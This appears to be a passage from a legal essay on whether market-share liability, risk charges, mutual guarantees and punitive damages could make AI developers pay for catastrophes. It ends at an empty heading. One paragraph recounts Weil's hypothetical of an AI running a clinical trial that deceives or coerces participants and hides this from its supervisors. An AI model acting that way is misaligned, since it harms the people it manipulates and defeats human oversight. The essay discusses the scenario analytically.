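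Larry Alexander, one of the theorists associated with this idea, had argued in a 1987 article that tort law was hard to justify as corrective justice. In his later work on Coleman, he described a narrower fund. People who commit intentional wrongs would pay fines based on their culpability, and the fines would go towards victims' losses. This would shift losses from victims who did not deserve them to wrongdoers who did.

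No government could run the drivers' pool as described, because nobody saw Fortune look at the shoes. A pool would be more practical for companies, because their sales are on record. A DES pool could have charged every manufacturer for each pill it sold, without determining which women took them.

Coleman's view on whether a pool is still corrective justice changed with his theory. A pool could satisfy his early theory, which didn't require the injurer to pay. Under his later theory, only Fate has a duty to repair Hurt's loss, although a pool that pays Hurt in full leaves Fate nothing to repair. According to Simons, Coleman added that corrective justice lets the state impose a loss on someone who was not responsible for it, as long as the state has a good reason. Simons replies that the state needs a good reason for everything it does, so Coleman still has to explain what corrective justice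 in particular requires.

A pool meets part of what corrective justice requires, since everyone who pays has done wrong and everyone who collects has suffered an injury. But Fortune would owe the same $5,000 even if Hurt had never been born. He owes it to the fund because of how he drove, while Hurt can claim from the fund because of his broken back. Because these reasons are separate, Weinrib's argument against combining deterrence and compensation applies directly.

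The argument from luck also makes it hard to explain why only accident victims may draw on the pool. If it is unfair for luck to separate Fate from Fortune, it seems equally unfair for luck to separate Amy, blinded by a careless driver, from Carol, blinded by a disease. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann accept this and question the whole division between corrective and distributive justice. But once Carol can draw on the fund, there is no obvious reason why careless drivers should finance it instead of taxpayers in general. A pool limited to careless payers and their victims may be a sensible policy, but luck alone doesn't justify those limits. The best case for such a pool combines a fine for carelessness with a distributive choice about whom to help.

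### Fischer's probability paradox

Any charge for risk depends on a measure of how much risk each person created. Fischer argues that the usual measures give the wrong results when several people endanger the same victim. If the only land mine in a road has an 80% chance of killing a driver, the person who left it, facing a possible $1 million judgment, has a reason to spend up to $800,000 on removing it. That reason weakens as other people add more mines, as in the earlier example with ten mines. Fischer calls this the probability paradox, in which each person has less reason to be careful as the world becomes more dangerous.

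His next example shows that the problem also affects payments for risk alone. Seven assassins, acting independently, each fire one bullet at a diplomat. Each has a 30% chance of hitting her, and her death would be a $1 million loss. The chance that all seven miss is 0.7⁷, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one hits her is about 92%.

If she survives, a court could charge each of the seven assassins $300,000 for a 30% risk. She would then collect $2.1 million for escaping a loss of $1 million. If one bullet killed her and nobody could tell who fired it, each assassin would owe a seventh of $1 million, or about $143,000, which is less than half of what he would owe if she lived. The court could instead divide the combined 92% risk equally and charge each assassin about $131,000. Those charges would add up to the value of the combined risk, but an assassin working alone would owe $300,000,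 so the presence of six others he has never met would reduce what he owes by more than half.

Fischer says the same thing would happen if a company exposed two people to nickel, and nickel and six other pollutants each carried a 30% risk of lung cancer. The company would owe $300,000 to the person exposed only to nickel and $131,000 to the person exposed to all seven pollutants.

How serious this is depends on the size of the risks, as the next table shows. The table divides the total risk of a $1 million loss equally among everyone who created it.

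| People endangering the same victim | Charge if each has a 30% chance of killing her | Charge if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $255,000 | $9,950 |
| 7 | $131,000 | $9,700 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $6,340 |

When each person creates only a small risk, adding people raises the chance of an injury almost in proportion to the reduction in each person's share of the bill, so each person's expected charge hardly changes until the group is large. When each person creates a large risk, the expected charge falls quickly, because extra people add little to the chance of a death that is already likely but still reduce each share. In a similar example from Fischer, a hunter who would owe half of the loss in a party of two owes a tenth of it in a party of ten. But the larger party is also more likely to hit somebody, and if each hunter has only a small chance of doing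 so, a hunter's expected bill is almost the same in both parties.

The paradox hardly applies to DES. Suppose a company has 10% of the market and the drug injures 100 women, so the company pays for ten of them. If its rivals then sell enough more to double total sales, the drug injures about 200 women and the company's share falls to 5%, so it still pays for ten. The rivals' pills went to other women and did not make the company's own pills less dangerous.

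Where the risks do overlap, an economist might deny that there is any paradox. It makes more sense to protect a clean lake than one already full of sludge, so perhaps polluters should take less care around the second. Fischer partly accepts this, but the economist's reasoning leads to an even lower charge than Fischer's figures suggest. If one of the seven assassins stays at home, the danger to the diplomat falls only from about 92% to 88%. Charging each assassin for the risk he could prevent alone, about 3.5 percentage points, would mean a charge of about $35,000. Seven such charges would raise roughly $247,000, far too little to compensate her for an expected loss of $918,000.

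Fischer answers that people have a moral duty to remove their mines, and that this duty doesn't normally shrink because others have left mines too. This is right about land mines, but it is a reason not to put a price on such conduct at all. The criminal law doesn't reduce an assassin's sentence because six others were shooting. A ban or a fixed penalty works better than a charge for a share of the risk when nobody should engage in the conduct.

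### One duty, several remedies

Simons takes a position between Schroeder and his critics. He thinks that a person's first duty is to be careful, and that paying for an injury he carelessly causes is a second-best way of respecting the victim's right. If so, damages for a completed wrong are only one possible remedy. The law could also let people in danger get an injunction, which is a court order to stop. It could let them collect payment for the risk before any harm happens, or require the person endangering them to prove in advance, with a bond or insurance, that he can pay for any injury.

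Coleman objected that this leaves nothing for corrective justice to correct, since an injunction comes before any loss. Simons replied that the injustice is the violation of the victim's right, and that a remedy need only restore the relationship that the violation upset. If we could predict that someone was about to drive drunk, a person he would endanger might be entitled to a court order stopping him.

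Simons admits to a difficulty, which is that everyone in danger could ask for the injunction and collect for the risk, but only someone who is injured has a claim for the injury. He isn't certain whether this shows that corrective justice includes several kinds of right or that some of these rights have a different basis.

His argument shows that the law need not wait for an injury before it can protect a particular person, but it gives less support to risk payments. An injunction protects people who are still in danger. Paying a pedestrian $5,000 for a near miss last week doesn't protect him from anything, and he has no loss to repair.

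The requirement to provide security avoids most of the objections to risk payments. Simons uses the term "conditional fault" for activities that are wrong unless the person doing them can guarantee to pay for the damage. Suppose a demolition company has $1 million and its explosives could destroy $50 million worth of nearby buildings. On this view, the company wrongs its neighbours by blasting without insurance, even if it is careful and nothing goes wrong. If it buys insurance, nobody receives a windfall for a risk that caused no harm, the company doesn't pay twice, and a neighbour whose house collapses can recover her whole loss. But the policy covers only the company's own blasting, so she can't claim on it if a different company's explosion brings down her house.

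## Which of these defences would hold in an AI catastrophe?

Some proposals for AI would make a developer pay for a disaster that a rival caused or that has not happened, unlike a demolition company's insurance, which covers damage the company itself causes. Most defences of market-share liability came from the DES cases, where companies had injured many women with equally dangerous pills, and not all of those defences apply to AI. The table shows which would hold in each of the four situations.

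| Situation | Each payer has wrongfully injured someone | Grouping the suspects | Weinrib's argument about the hunters | Charging for risk, as a tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Many harms, models unidentified | Holds for developers whose models caused many of the harms | Holds if a careless developer was probably the source | May hold, and would make each developer liable for the whole loss | Holds |
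| B. One catastrophe, model unidentified | Fails | Holds on the same condition | May hold, with the same result | Holds |
| C. One catastrophe, responsible developer can't pay | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| D. No catastrophe yet | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |

The arguments in the last column support taking money from developers, but they do not establish that any particular victim has a right to receive it. A court that wants to treat the payment as damages needs an argument from one of the other three columns.

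### Situation A: many frauds

In situation A, criminals have used downloaded AI models to rob thousands of people, and investigators can't match any theft to a model. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits AI when nobody can tell which company is responsible. Lior's reasons are that a few very large companies dominate the industry, their systems use similar algorithms, and some harm may take years to appear, as it did with DES. Lior also expects the rule to encourage companies to track the products they release.

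But two models with similar algorithms can differ greatly in how readily they help a fraudster. Courts have mostly confined market-share liability to products they call "fungible". Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, found that judges use this word variously for products that are interchangeable to buyers, look alike, or are equally dangerous. Only equal danger matters for dividing damages, and DES pills met that test even though they came in many colours and sizes.

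Where products differ, Rostron would replace market share with the best available estimate of the danger each company created. Judges already make small adjustments of this kind. Because DES pills came in different strengths, a court could count milligrams instead of pills. One court allowed market-share liability for an additive that made up 2% to 15% of petrol, although another refused it for benzene, which made up between zero and 5%. For vaccines, Rostron suggests adjusting the sales figures with the results of product tests.

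A court could try to divide damages among AI developers in the same way. Suppose developer i supplies a fraction qᵢ of all downloads, and in tests its model helps with a fraction rᵢ of attempted frauds. The developer's share of the damages is then qᵢrᵢ divided by the sum of these products for all developers. The table gives an invented example.

| Developer | Share of downloads | Attempted frauds the model helps with | Share of damages |
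|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| Y | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Z | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Developer Z has a tenth of the market and owes 40% of the damages. Even that may be too little, because criminals will tend to choose the model that helps them most, and only their downloads matter here. Relying on tests also raises a problem that Ramakrishnan sees in tort law generally. Fear of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, so somebody else would have to run the tests.

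Rostron, a former lawyer for a gun-control organisation, has a different method for guns: where police can trace some of the weapons used in crimes, a court could divide liability for the untraced ones in the same proportions. This works only if the traceable cases are a fair sample. Suppose there are 1,200 frauds and investigators trace 200 of them, half to developer X's model and half to developer Y's. Each developer would then pay for 500 of the other 1,000. But if X's users leave more traces, so that investigators trace half of X's frauds and only a tenth of Y's, then X's model was used in 200 frauds and Y's in 1,000. X would pay for 500 of the untraced frauds when its model was used in only 100 of them. X could correct this only if its records could prove which frauds did not involve its model.

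Rostron concedes that some plaintiffs will get no help from any method of dividing liability. If only one company's product has the defect, the other companies have done nothing wrong. If a plaintiff can't show that this kind of product injured her, there is no liability to divide. Many fraud victims will be in that second position, since they may never learn whether the thief used AI.

If investigators can establish that much, situation A is the easiest of the four to defend. A developer whose model was probably used in a hundred or more separate frauds can't plausibly deny that it injured someone, and over that many cases its payments should come close to the harm its model caused. But the frauds must be separate, so a gang that used one model to rob 5,000 people counts as one case.

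Weinrib's objection to *Sindell* is also weaker here. He argued that a company selling DES only in New York had not endangered women in California. But a criminal can download a model anywhere and use it against a victim anywhere, so a developer that carelessly releases one may endanger everyone who is later robbed. Weinrib's argument about the hunters might then apply and make each developer liable for a victim's entire loss, which would give developers good reason to prefer liability by market share.

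### Situation B: one worm and five suspects

In situation B, a single worm has done $100 billion of damage, and any one of five developers' models may have written it. Four of the five developers have injured nobody, so the argument that every payer must have injured someone fails, and each developer can deny owing anything without contradicting itself.

Grouping can still work, but only among developers that were at fault and might have been the source. Suppose the five models are equally likely to have written the worm, and one of the developers had taken reasonable care. There is an 80% chance that one of the four careless developers was responsible, so those four owe $20 billion each and the victims bear the remaining $20 billion. If three developers had taken reasonable care, the chance falls to 40% and the victims recover nothing. That seems right under negligence law, since probably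 nobody wronged them.

Under strict liability, a careful developer would also be liable if its model turned out to be the source, so all five would belong to the group and each would owe $20 billion. Weil favours strict liability for advanced AI, and a model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose it for catastrophes that frontier models cause. Strict liability would make grouping easier to use but harder to defend as corrective justice, because some members would have done nothing careless.

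AI developers have a way to clear themselves that the DES makers lacked, because copies of a downloaded model survive, whereas a pill is gone once a patient swallows it. Investigators could ask each of the five models to write a similar worm. If a model never came close, that would be good evidence in its developer's favour, though not conclusive, because whoever made the worm may have modified the model first.

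Weinrib's argument about the hunters may also apply here. All five developers carelessly endangered the same people, and each release made it harder to tell whose model caused the damage. The victims could then try to collect the full $100 billion from the richest developer. This argument is no stronger for AI than it was for hunting, since it still depends on counting the difficulty of proving a claim as part of the original injury.

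### Situation C: a rival's unpaid debt

None of these arguments helps in situation C, where everyone knows whose model caused the disaster. The developer's rivals can prove that they didn't cause it, so they can't be included in any group of suspects. Friedman's proposal would make them pay anyway. It copies the guaranty associations of American states, through which insurance companies cover the obligations of an insolvent member.

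Suppose the damage is $100 billion and the responsible developer can pay only $30 billion. Four rivals then owe the other $70 billion in proportion to the risk each poses. If the formula gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total risk, they pay $28 billion, $21 billion, $14 billion and $7 billion. The rivals are therefore paying to repair a wrong that the insolvent developer committed.

The best defence of Friedman's scheme may be to treat it as a mutual guarantee. A creditor can demand payment from someone who guaranteed the debt in advance, though not normally from a bystander. If building frontier models is an example of what Simons calls conditional fault, a developer that can't cover the harm it might do has to provide security, and it could do so by joining a mutual guarantee. Each developer would then contribute because of the danger in its own work, although its money might go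 to another developer's victims.

This defence works only if the scheme exists before the disaster. A court that invented the guarantee afterwards would be making developers pay for a disaster they had no part in. Friedman does assume that a statute would create the scheme, and American nuclear power provides a precedent. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest.

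Friedman mainly wants to give developers a reason to watch one another. In the example, the rival with 40% of the risk would pay $28 billion after the disaster. Sharing a safety tool that made the disaster one percentage point less likely, for instance, would lower its expected bill by $280 million. At present it would save nothing. But a rival with 10% of the risk would save only $70 million, so it would not spend $100 million on the same tool, even though the four companies together would save $700 million. They would need to share the cost, and Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, or to set up a mutual insurer.

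The scheme could also make developers more reckless, since others would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals should owe nothing until the responsible company has paid everything it can. That company then stands to lose as much as it does today. Friedman hesitates to insist on this, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to an important safety discovery, or might have to sell its technology to someone less scrupulous. If the rivals instead started paying once the damage passed $10 billion, the developer in the example would keep $20 billion that it would otherwise have lost. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay, which would also leave the debt with the company that did wrong.

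The scheme still has two limits. It takes effect only after a court has found someone liable under ordinary law, so if courts rarely do, rivals are unlikely to have to pay. And a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic would cost more than the whole industry could pay.

### Situation D: charging for a near miss

In situation D there is no catastrophe, so nobody has a loss to repair. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts impose liability for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, by awarding punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been much worse.

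Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants fall ill, each with losses of $100,000, for a total of $10 million in ordinary damages. The court also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred receives a further $20 million in punitive damages.

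Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, $2 billion in the example. C_P is the plaintiff's loss, and C_T is the total harm that courts can compensate. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of her injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harm.

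The last fraction gives a larger share of the punitive damages to people harmed in accidents that reveal more danger. Suppose the same system does $10 million of harm by deceiving patients and another $10 million through ordinary dosing errors, and E_P is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the errors, for an average of 0.6. The deceived patients would share about $1.67 billion in punitive damages, and the patients harmed by dosing errors would share about $330 million.

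Weil's proposal avoids one objection to market-share liability, because the developer did injure the people it pays. The $100,000 in compensatory damages repairs that injury. But the other $20 million, in punitive damages, doesn't repair anything the plaintiff lost, since its size depends on the danger to people who are not in court. Civil recourse theory allows punitive damages, but usually because the defendant treated the plaintiff outrageously, whereas Weil wants them available without malice or recklessness. The extra money is a charge for risk, collected when the plaintiff is injured. Weil comes close to accepting this by suggesting that a statute could divert part of the money to an AI safety fund.

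Existing law is a serious obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. They have also been reluctant to award a high multiple of the plaintiff's loss, and the multiple in the clinical trial is 200.

The scheme also depends on smaller accidents happening often enough. Weil suggests calculating C_T from the harm that the system has done, which gives the developer the right incentive only if an accident was certain. If there was a 10% chance that the system would ever cause a smaller accident, the developer could expect to pay only a tenth of the $2 billion. Calculating C_T from the harm that was likely when the developer released the system would correct this, but the award after an accident would then be $20 billion. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil puts the limit of current insurance policies at around $10 billion.

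In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepts a similar limit on what punitive damages can cover. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, they can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion, but it falls to $100 billion if there are only ten near misses for each catastrophe.

Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and answers that courts should give heavy weight to E_P. That would help in cases that reach court, but a developer that prevented all the small accidents would never be in court.

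Trout (2024) adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that juries' estimates of catastrophic risk would vary widely, and that developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury makes it with better information because it has seen how the system failed. The awards would not have to be accurate in every case, as long as juries did not consistently set them too high or too low.

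Trout would charge developers without waiting for an accident. Anyone training a model above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the risk of disaster. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was. Because developers have a reason to understate the danger, Trout would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. This method is designed to make honesty the best strategy when most other people are answering honestly. The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

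Trout calls the fee a Pigouvian tax, and it doesn't repair a wrong done to anyone. It could be compensation for the danger itself, since on Schroeder's view endangering people already wrongs them. But if the 0.2% risk in Weil's example threatened all eight billion people equally, the developer would owe each of them 25 cents. Trout would spend the money on safety research instead, which makes more sense but isn't corrective justice.

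Weil supports taxes on carbon dioxide because every ton does the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. He thinks AI is different on both counts, since a specific system will usually have done the harm, and two systems of the same size may be very unequally dangerous. We also can't yet measure how dangerous a system is before its release. But Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover required for more capable models. Insurers would still have to estimate the risk before release to set a premium, though they would lose money if their estimate was too low.

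### Is racing a joint wrong?

A developer in situation C might have contributed to the disaster without building the model that caused it. Friedman describes the race to build advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that they all slow down for safety, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. He quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who says he stopped holding back on AI after concluding that it would happen with or without him: "So you can either be a spectator or a participant."

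If the developers' race counts as a joint activity, perhaps each should be liable for what the others do. Lawyers call this concerted action. It would be the best ground for making the rivals pay in situation C, because it makes a person liable even when everyone knows that someone else caused the harm. A standard example is an illegal street race, in which both drivers are usually liable if one hits a pedestrian.

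But AI developers, unlike street racers, haven't agreed to race each other. Rostron explains that the doctrines of conspiracy and concerted action cover defendants who cooperate or agree to do something wrongful. In Friedman's prisoner's dilemma, the companies keep racing because they can't trust one another enough to stop, and each speeds up in response to the others without cooperating with them.

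Some scholars would accept less than an agreement as grounds for collective liability. Rostron cites Kenneth Abraham, who argues that the best justification for such liability is some form of collective action, including conduct that is independent "but consciously parallel". Lior reports a moral argument that companies are all partly responsible for a flawed product if they learn from one another's experience and follow the same safety standards. AI developers that watch each other's releases might fit either description, but so would two petrol stations that match each other's prices. The California judges had good reason to reject concerted action in *Sindell*, since under such a loose test almost every competitive industry would be acting in concert.

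A joint safety standard would be better evidence. In *Hall v. DuPont*, a 1972 case about blasting caps, a federal court shifted the burden of proving causation to manufacturers that had followed inadequate industry-wide safety standards. A few AI developers that wrote a careless standard together would resemble those manufacturers more than the 200 DES makers did. But shifting the burden would help victims only in situation B, because in situation C the rivals can easily meet it by identifying the developer whose model did the damage.

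A victim might argue instead that a rival did cause the disaster. Suppose company X carelessly releases a powerful model for anyone to download. Company Y skips its safety tests to keep up, and its next model causes a catastrophe that the tests would have prevented. If Y would have run the tests had X not released its model, then X's release was a factual cause of the catastrophe, and the victim would not need to rely on market shares or grouping.

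She would face the difficulty that the law also refuses to hold people liable for very remote consequences. Weil considers a similar chain, in which Meta's Llama model helps Chinese developers catch up and OpenAI then hurries, and says it is "just not plausible" to hold Meta liable. *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) makes the same point about any developer whose disclosures speed up its rivals. Y also made its own decision to skip the tests. And it's doubtful whether the pressure X put on Y was wrongful, because ordinary competition puts pressure on everybody, and someone who makes better pizza isn't to blame if a struggling rival neglects hygiene.

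Like Voyiakis's hunters in the same party, developers could plan together and agree on safety measures. But competition law may discourage this, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption in the statute. It would be harsh to blame companies for not making an agreement they had reason to think was illegal.

Unless the developers agree on something, racing is parallel conduct and doesn't give the victim of one company's model a claim against the others. It still gives a legislature a good reason to impose a charge on all of them, because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

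### Doubts about suing developers at all

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks tort liability threatens the AI industry. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that American innovation has done best where liability was limited, as with software and rocket launches, and that judges could change this for AI without a legislative vote. He would prefer developers and their business customers to divide most risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms.

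*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that meet a high standard of care. In return, certified developers would gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models.

That protection would matter a lot in situations A and B, where the harm comes from criminals. Certified developers would drop out of the group of suspects, like blood suppliers shielded by statute. If three of the five developers in situation B had certificates, there would be only a 40% chance that one of the other two was the source, so a victim would recover nothing. A supporter of Ball's plan could reply that the three had earned their protection by taking more care than the law now demands. But the victim would have no claim against them even if it were certain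 that one of their models had written the worm.

Contracts don't solve this problem, because the people a worm harms have usually never dealt with the developer. Ball says a contract could include compensation for outsiders, but outsiders would have no part in negotiating it.

He accepts that his contract system probably would not cover catastrophes on its own. He also thinks that liability does little to prevent them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. He suggests that collective insurance like the nuclear industry's may be the long-term answer as the risks become better understood. His view of pooling is close to Friedman's, though he is much more sceptical of tort law.

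If Ball is right about managers, his point also counts against Friedman's scheme. A manager who ignores a small chance of bankrupting her own company will probably ignore a small chance of owing $28 billion for someone else's disaster. She would find it harder to ignore an insurance premium or a fee like Trout's, because the company would have to pay it even if nothing went wrong.

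## Should courts or legislatures create such a charge?

Trout would have a government agency charge developers a fee, Friedman would have a statute make rivals pay, and Weil would leave much of the work to courts. The Supreme Court of Iowa rejected market-share liability partly because it thought a legislature should decide the matter. That objection doesn't depend on whether the charge is just, so someone could accept it and still believe that the DES makers owed Judith Sindell money.

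### How the judges divided

Justice Mosk, writing for the majority in *Sindell*, argued that modern industry produces goods that can injure people but can't be traced to a particular maker. He said courts could either apply the old rules and deny victims compensation, or adapt the rules. The Supreme Court of California had a model for adapting them in a 1944 argument by one of its judges, Roger Traynor. He had argued that a manufacturer should be liable for a defective product even without proof of negligence, because it can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. American courts began to adopt strict liability for defective products about twenty years later.

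Justice Richardson replied in dissent that the majority had done much more than shift the burden of proof. Sindell couldn't prove causation and the companies couldn't disprove it, so whichever side bore the burden would lose. He also thought the rule unfair to other victims. Someone who knows who injured her recovers nothing if that person is bankrupt, while a woman who can't name the maker of the pills could collect from several solvent companies. This complaint lost some of its force in 1988, when the court held that a plaintiff can't recover the shares of companies missing from the case. Richardson wanted the legislature to decide, and mentioned a proposal for a tribunal that would pay victims from a tax on all manufacturers.

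The Supreme Court of Missouri rejected market-share liability in *Zafft v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1984). The judges saw too great a risk that the responsible company was not among the defendants. They also feared that the rule would discourage drug research without making drugs safer, because a company could be liable however careful it was. The court later applied *Zafft* against the city of St. Louis, which had sued paint makers for the cost of removing lead paint from private homes. In that case, *City of St. Louis v. Benjamin Moore Company*, the city could identify the homes but not the companies whose paint was in them. It lost by four votes to three, according to the ABA Journal's *St. Louis Lead-Paint Suit Fails*.

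Oregon's supreme court went further in *Senn v. Merrell-Dow* (1988), a case about a childhood vaccine. The plaintiffs had sued only two manufacturers, so the case closely resembled that of the two hunters. The court still refused to shift the burden of proof, and said that such a profound change in tort law was a matter for the legislature.

The Illinois Supreme Court had more experience to draw on in *Smith v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1990), because trial judges in California had already tried to apply *Sindell*. One in Los Angeles had spent over four weeks studying the DES market and concluded that the sales data did not exist. Sandra Smith's mother got her DES from a Chicago clinic that dispensed drugs by number, and hers was "Tab 98". Smith had not sued 63 of the 81 companies that might have made it, and only eight defendants remained in the case. The court noted that every court to adopt market-share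 liability had done so before hearing evidence on whether anyone could calculate the shares. Four states had adopted some version by then, and each had rejected the others' versions at least in part.

In *Collins v. Eli Lilly Co.* (1984), Wisconsin's supreme court agreed that market shares were nearly impossible to determine but drew the opposite conclusion. It told juries to consider each company's conduct as well as its market share, including whether the company had tested DES, warned of its dangers or led the way in selling it. The court reasoned that every company had added to the risk, companies could absorb the loss better than the victim, and damages would encourage testing. In *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), the court extended the rule to lead pigment in house paint, although the pigments were not chemically identical.

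Counts of how many states accept the rule are about twenty years old and hard to reconcile. Gifford estimated in 2006 that probably more than half of American jurisdictions reject it even for DES, and that almost all courts refuse to extend it to other products. Geistfeld cites a survey that found only nine jurisdictions had rejected it. Gifford may be including federal courts' predictions of how state courts would rule, since one of the two cases he cites is such a prediction.

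### Gifford's two boundaries

Gifford thinks courts got into difficulty by borrowing only part of an idea from workers' compensation. He calls the rule for who may claim the "compensation entitlement boundary" and the rule for who must pay the "liability boundary". In an ordinary tort case, proof that the defendant wrongfully caused the injury establishes both who may claim and who must pay.

Workers' compensation laws replaced that proof with written rules. The American laws followed those of Germany (1884) and England (1897). The English act covered accidents "arising out of and in the course of employment", whoever was to blame. According to German figures from the period, the injured worker alone was at fault in about 24% of accidents, and employers had to pay for those too. In return, workers received only part of their lost wages, usually half or two-thirds.

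Diseases were harder to deal with, because a worker might have met the same hazard in several factories. In 1906 Parliament added a schedule that matched diseases to kinds of work. A worker with a listed disease could claim from the last employer to give him that kind of work in the previous twelve months, without proving where he had contracted it. The American scheme for black lung disease has a similar rule. These laws are a close precedent for charging a company for harm that a competitor may have done. The last employer could be liable without anyone believing it was the cause, and employers could read the rule before they hired anyone.

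According to Gifford, Calabresi and other scholars persuaded courts to relax the causation requirement to pursue the same goals, but ignored the written limits that had replaced it. His best example of the result is *Thomas*. The jury would have to work out when each of the three houses where the child had lived had been painted, and which companies were selling pigment in those years. It would then have to weigh each company's market share against how badly it had behaved, with no instructions on how much each should count. By contrast, a Florida scheme for babies injured at birth sets contributions by a detailed formula based on insurance premiums. Gifford concedes that such a formula is a poor guide to who caused what, but thinks it works reasonably well for raising money.

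The argument proves less than it seems to, because Gifford accepts that the first boundary rarely causes trouble when one person sues. Courts do lack a good way to decide how much each company should pay, but how serious that problem is depends on the product. It is worse for lead paint than for DES. In one Pennsylvania case, the paint could have gone onto the house at any time between 1870 and 1977, while a DES daughter's mother took pills made to a single formula during one pregnancy. AI developers may have better records of recent downloads, but their models are not equally dangerous.

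Gifford also thinks a federal appeals court stayed within its abilities when it allowed 64 asbestos claims without proof of whose asbestos had harmed which worker. All the plaintiffs had worked at the same shipyard, and every defendant's asbestos had contributed to the dust there. Gifford testified in 2005 for a bill to undo some of the effects of *Thomas*, so he was not a neutral observer of that case.

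### What a legislature can do

Only legislatures have the authority to tax. Gifford says no court has admitted that market-share liability works as "a targeted tax on manufacturers". But if this liability is closer to a fine paid to victims, courts' lack of taxing power doesn't rule out every version they might create, because judges have always ordered wrongdoers to pay. Courts' authority is much weaker in situation C, where the rivals had no part in the disaster, and in situation D, where nobody has been harmed.

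A legislature's authority also has limits. In 1911 New York's highest court struck down the state's first workers' compensation law because it made employers pay without fault. Six years later the US Supreme Court upheld a replacement, partly because nobody has a right to insist that the rules of liability stay the same. Gifford asks whether the requirement of causation is any more fundamental than the requirement of fault seemed in 1911.

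Judges have had less freedom than legislatures to drop the requirement to prove causation. In *Cimino v. Raymark*, a trial judge in Texas sorted asbestos victims into five groups by disease. He planned to try sample cases from each group and award everyone else in it the average amount, much like the payment schedules that legislatures have enacted. An appeals court stopped him, partly on the ground that due process requires proof of causation for each individual.

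A legislature is better placed than a court to create such a charge because it can do without past sales records. The Illinois judges favored legislatures partly because they can hold hearings, but no hearing would have recovered the sales records that the Los Angeles judge could not find. A court that follows *Sindell* has to claim that each company's payments roughly match the harm it did, so poor data undermine its order. A legislature can base the charge on current revenue or insurance premiums instead. It can also require developers to keep records from now on, whereas a court has to work with whatever records have survived.

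Companies can respond to a charge only if they know about it before they act. The Illinois judges doubted that making companies pay some 40 years after they sold DES would make any drug safer. Court decisions also gave companies little to plan by. *Illinois Rejects Market Share Liability* (Zitzer and Ginsberg, 1991) lists questions that *Sindell* left open, including how much of the market a plaintiff must sue and who must prove each company's share. California took eight years to settle that each company owes only its own share. Washington's supreme court adopted another version in 1984, under which defendants count as having equal market shares unless they prove otherwise.

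The table shows how much the answers differ when a woman who lost $1 million sues a single company that has 10% of every relevant market and can't prove it did not make the pills.

| State | What the company owes |
|---|---|
| California | Nothing, because 10% is too small a share to shift the burden of proof |
| Washington | $100,000 if it can prove its market share, otherwise $1 million |
| Wisconsin | $1 million, unless someone brings other companies into the case |
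| New York | $100,000 |
| Illinois, Iowa and Missouri | Nothing |

A careless company can't complain much about this uncertainty. It already had a duty to test its drug, though it could not foresee how much it would owe or to whom. Statutes don't always give fair warning either. New York's legislature, for example, revived expired DES claims decades after the drug was sold. But a legislature can choose to charge only for future conduct, while a court that makes a new rule normally applies it to the parties in front of it.

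Richardson predicted that market-share liability would fall mainly on the companies that could be sued in California. A legislature can charge every developer that does business in its jurisdiction, including those that no victim has sued, and can do so before any of them goes bankrupt. This is mainly an advantage of national legislatures, because a state like Illinois can't tax a company that has no connection with it. Even Congress would struggle to collect from a foreign group that posts a model's weights online.

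Voters can also remove legislators who set a charge badly. In many American states they can remove judges too, but judges are not supposed to decide cases by asking what voters want. Accountability to voters is worth less when a few rich companies would pay the charge and the people it would protect are scattered. A legislature that takes up a problem also may not compensate the victims. The DES bill that Richardson cited would have paid for screening and stopped health plans from excluding women exposed to the drug, but his description of it mentions no damages from the manufacturers.

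### How jurors divide blame

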